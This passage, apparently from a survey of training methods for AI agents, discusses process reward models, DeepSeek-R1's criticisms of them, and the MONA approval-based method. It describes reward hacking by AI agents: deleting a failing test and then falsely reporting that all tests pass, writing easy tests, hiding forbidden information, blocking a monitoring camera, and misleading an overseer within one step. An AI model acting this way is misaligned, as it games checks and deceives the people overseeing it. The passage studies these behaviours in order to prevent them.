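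Some methods count step scores only if the final result is correct. *HaPRL* (2026) does this for agents that search images. This removes the reward for steps that look good but lead to a wrong result, but also for good investigation in a run that fails for another reason. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) applies the same condition to reasoning and has a judge sort the steps into five categories. It rewards useful steps and penalizes mechanical, redundant, backtracking and mistaken ones.

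Penalties like these can discourage exploration. Suppose a correct solution has six useful steps, two checks that the judge calls redundant, and two dead ends. The share of useful steps is 60%, and leaving out the checks raises it to 75%. The checks found nothing in this solution, but they might find an error in the next one.

A benchmark may not reveal such problems. Chen and colleagues warn in their survey of long tasks that the step signals used to train agents and those used to evaluate them may share assumptions about progress. If both reward opening the expected files, an agent that opens them for show will score higher in both training and evaluation.

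### DeepSeek's objections

DeepSeek's 2025 report on its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lists process reward models among the company's unsuccessful attempts. The developers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning. Judging whether a step was correct was also hard, because automatic labels weren't good enough and human labels didn't scale. They expected models to exploit any learned scorer, and retraining the scorer would take more computing and complicate training. They still considered process reward models useful for ranking finished answers.

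Defining a step is less of a problem for agents because their turns have clear boundaries, although a single turn may contain several decisions. Labelling steps remains more of a problem. Continuations measure something other than whether a step is correct, and the best judge in Fan and colleagues' study still missed about a third of first errors.

Cheng and colleagues reply that much of the damage from exploitation came from adding up the scores, not from the scorer. Their results support this, but their best model still needed some checked answers. Choudhury retrained the scorer on the agent's latest behaviour in each round, which allowed further improvement until the third. Liu and colleagues update the scorer throughout training, using only comparisons of whole runs. They agree with much of DeepSeek's criticism, describing handmade step labels as costly, biased and open to exploitation,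 and they avoid using them.

### Approval that looks ahead

Step judgments can also prevent a kind of cheating that final verdicts encourage. Suppose the coding agent deletes a failing test at turn 15, then reports at turn 58 that all tests pass. If the reviewer approves, ordinary training also credits the deletion, and the agent learns to prepare the deception in advance.

Uesato and colleagues had already argued that judging individual actions removes this incentive, because an action gains nothing from its effect on later feedback. Farquhar and colleagues turned the idea into a training method in *MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The agent's credit for each step is

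$$c_t = r^I_t + r^A_t$$

where $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_t$ is the approval of an overseer, who estimates how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent never receives credit for later rewards. The overseer does the looking ahead, and approval plays roughly the role of the advantage, except that someone predicts it instead of measuring it from results.

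Suppose, with invented numbers, that the overseer gives the deletion an approval of −0.1 and that the deletion raises the expected final reward by 0.5. Ordinary training with both signals gives turn 15 a total of +0.4, so the agent learns to delete more tests. Under MONA the total is −0.1, because only the approval counts. The overseer only has to see no good reason for deleting the test, and can do that without discovering the plan.

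The experiments covered three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests and then code to pass them, and ordinary training taught it to write easy tests. In another, a model learned to hide information it wasn't supposed to use in its review of a loan application. In the third, an agent in a small grid world learned to block the camera that monitored it. MONA prevented the cheating in each case. Both language-model settings had only two steps, and the approval came from models and programs, so the method still needs to be tested with human overseers and on long runs.

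MONA's agents gave up some of the reward that ordinary agents collected by cheating, as intended, but they also give up good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Suppose an odd diagnostic test at turn 10 has an approval of −0.05 but raises the expected final reward by 0.2. Ordinary training reinforces the test with the sum, +0.15, while MONA counts only the approval and discourages it. An agent trained with MONA can still find surprising single actions, but it can't learn a surprising strategy by seeing that it works.

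MONA also doesn't stop the agent from fooling the overseer within a single step. A misleading summary at turn 60 can still win approval. If the wrong configuration file looks right to the overseer, the edit at turn 12 gets approved, and the failure at turn 41 doesn't lower that edit's reward. The overseer can learn from the failure and judge the next attempt differently. But if approval simply follows how earlier attempts turned out, it starts to reward actions for their results again, which brings back the incentive to cheat.
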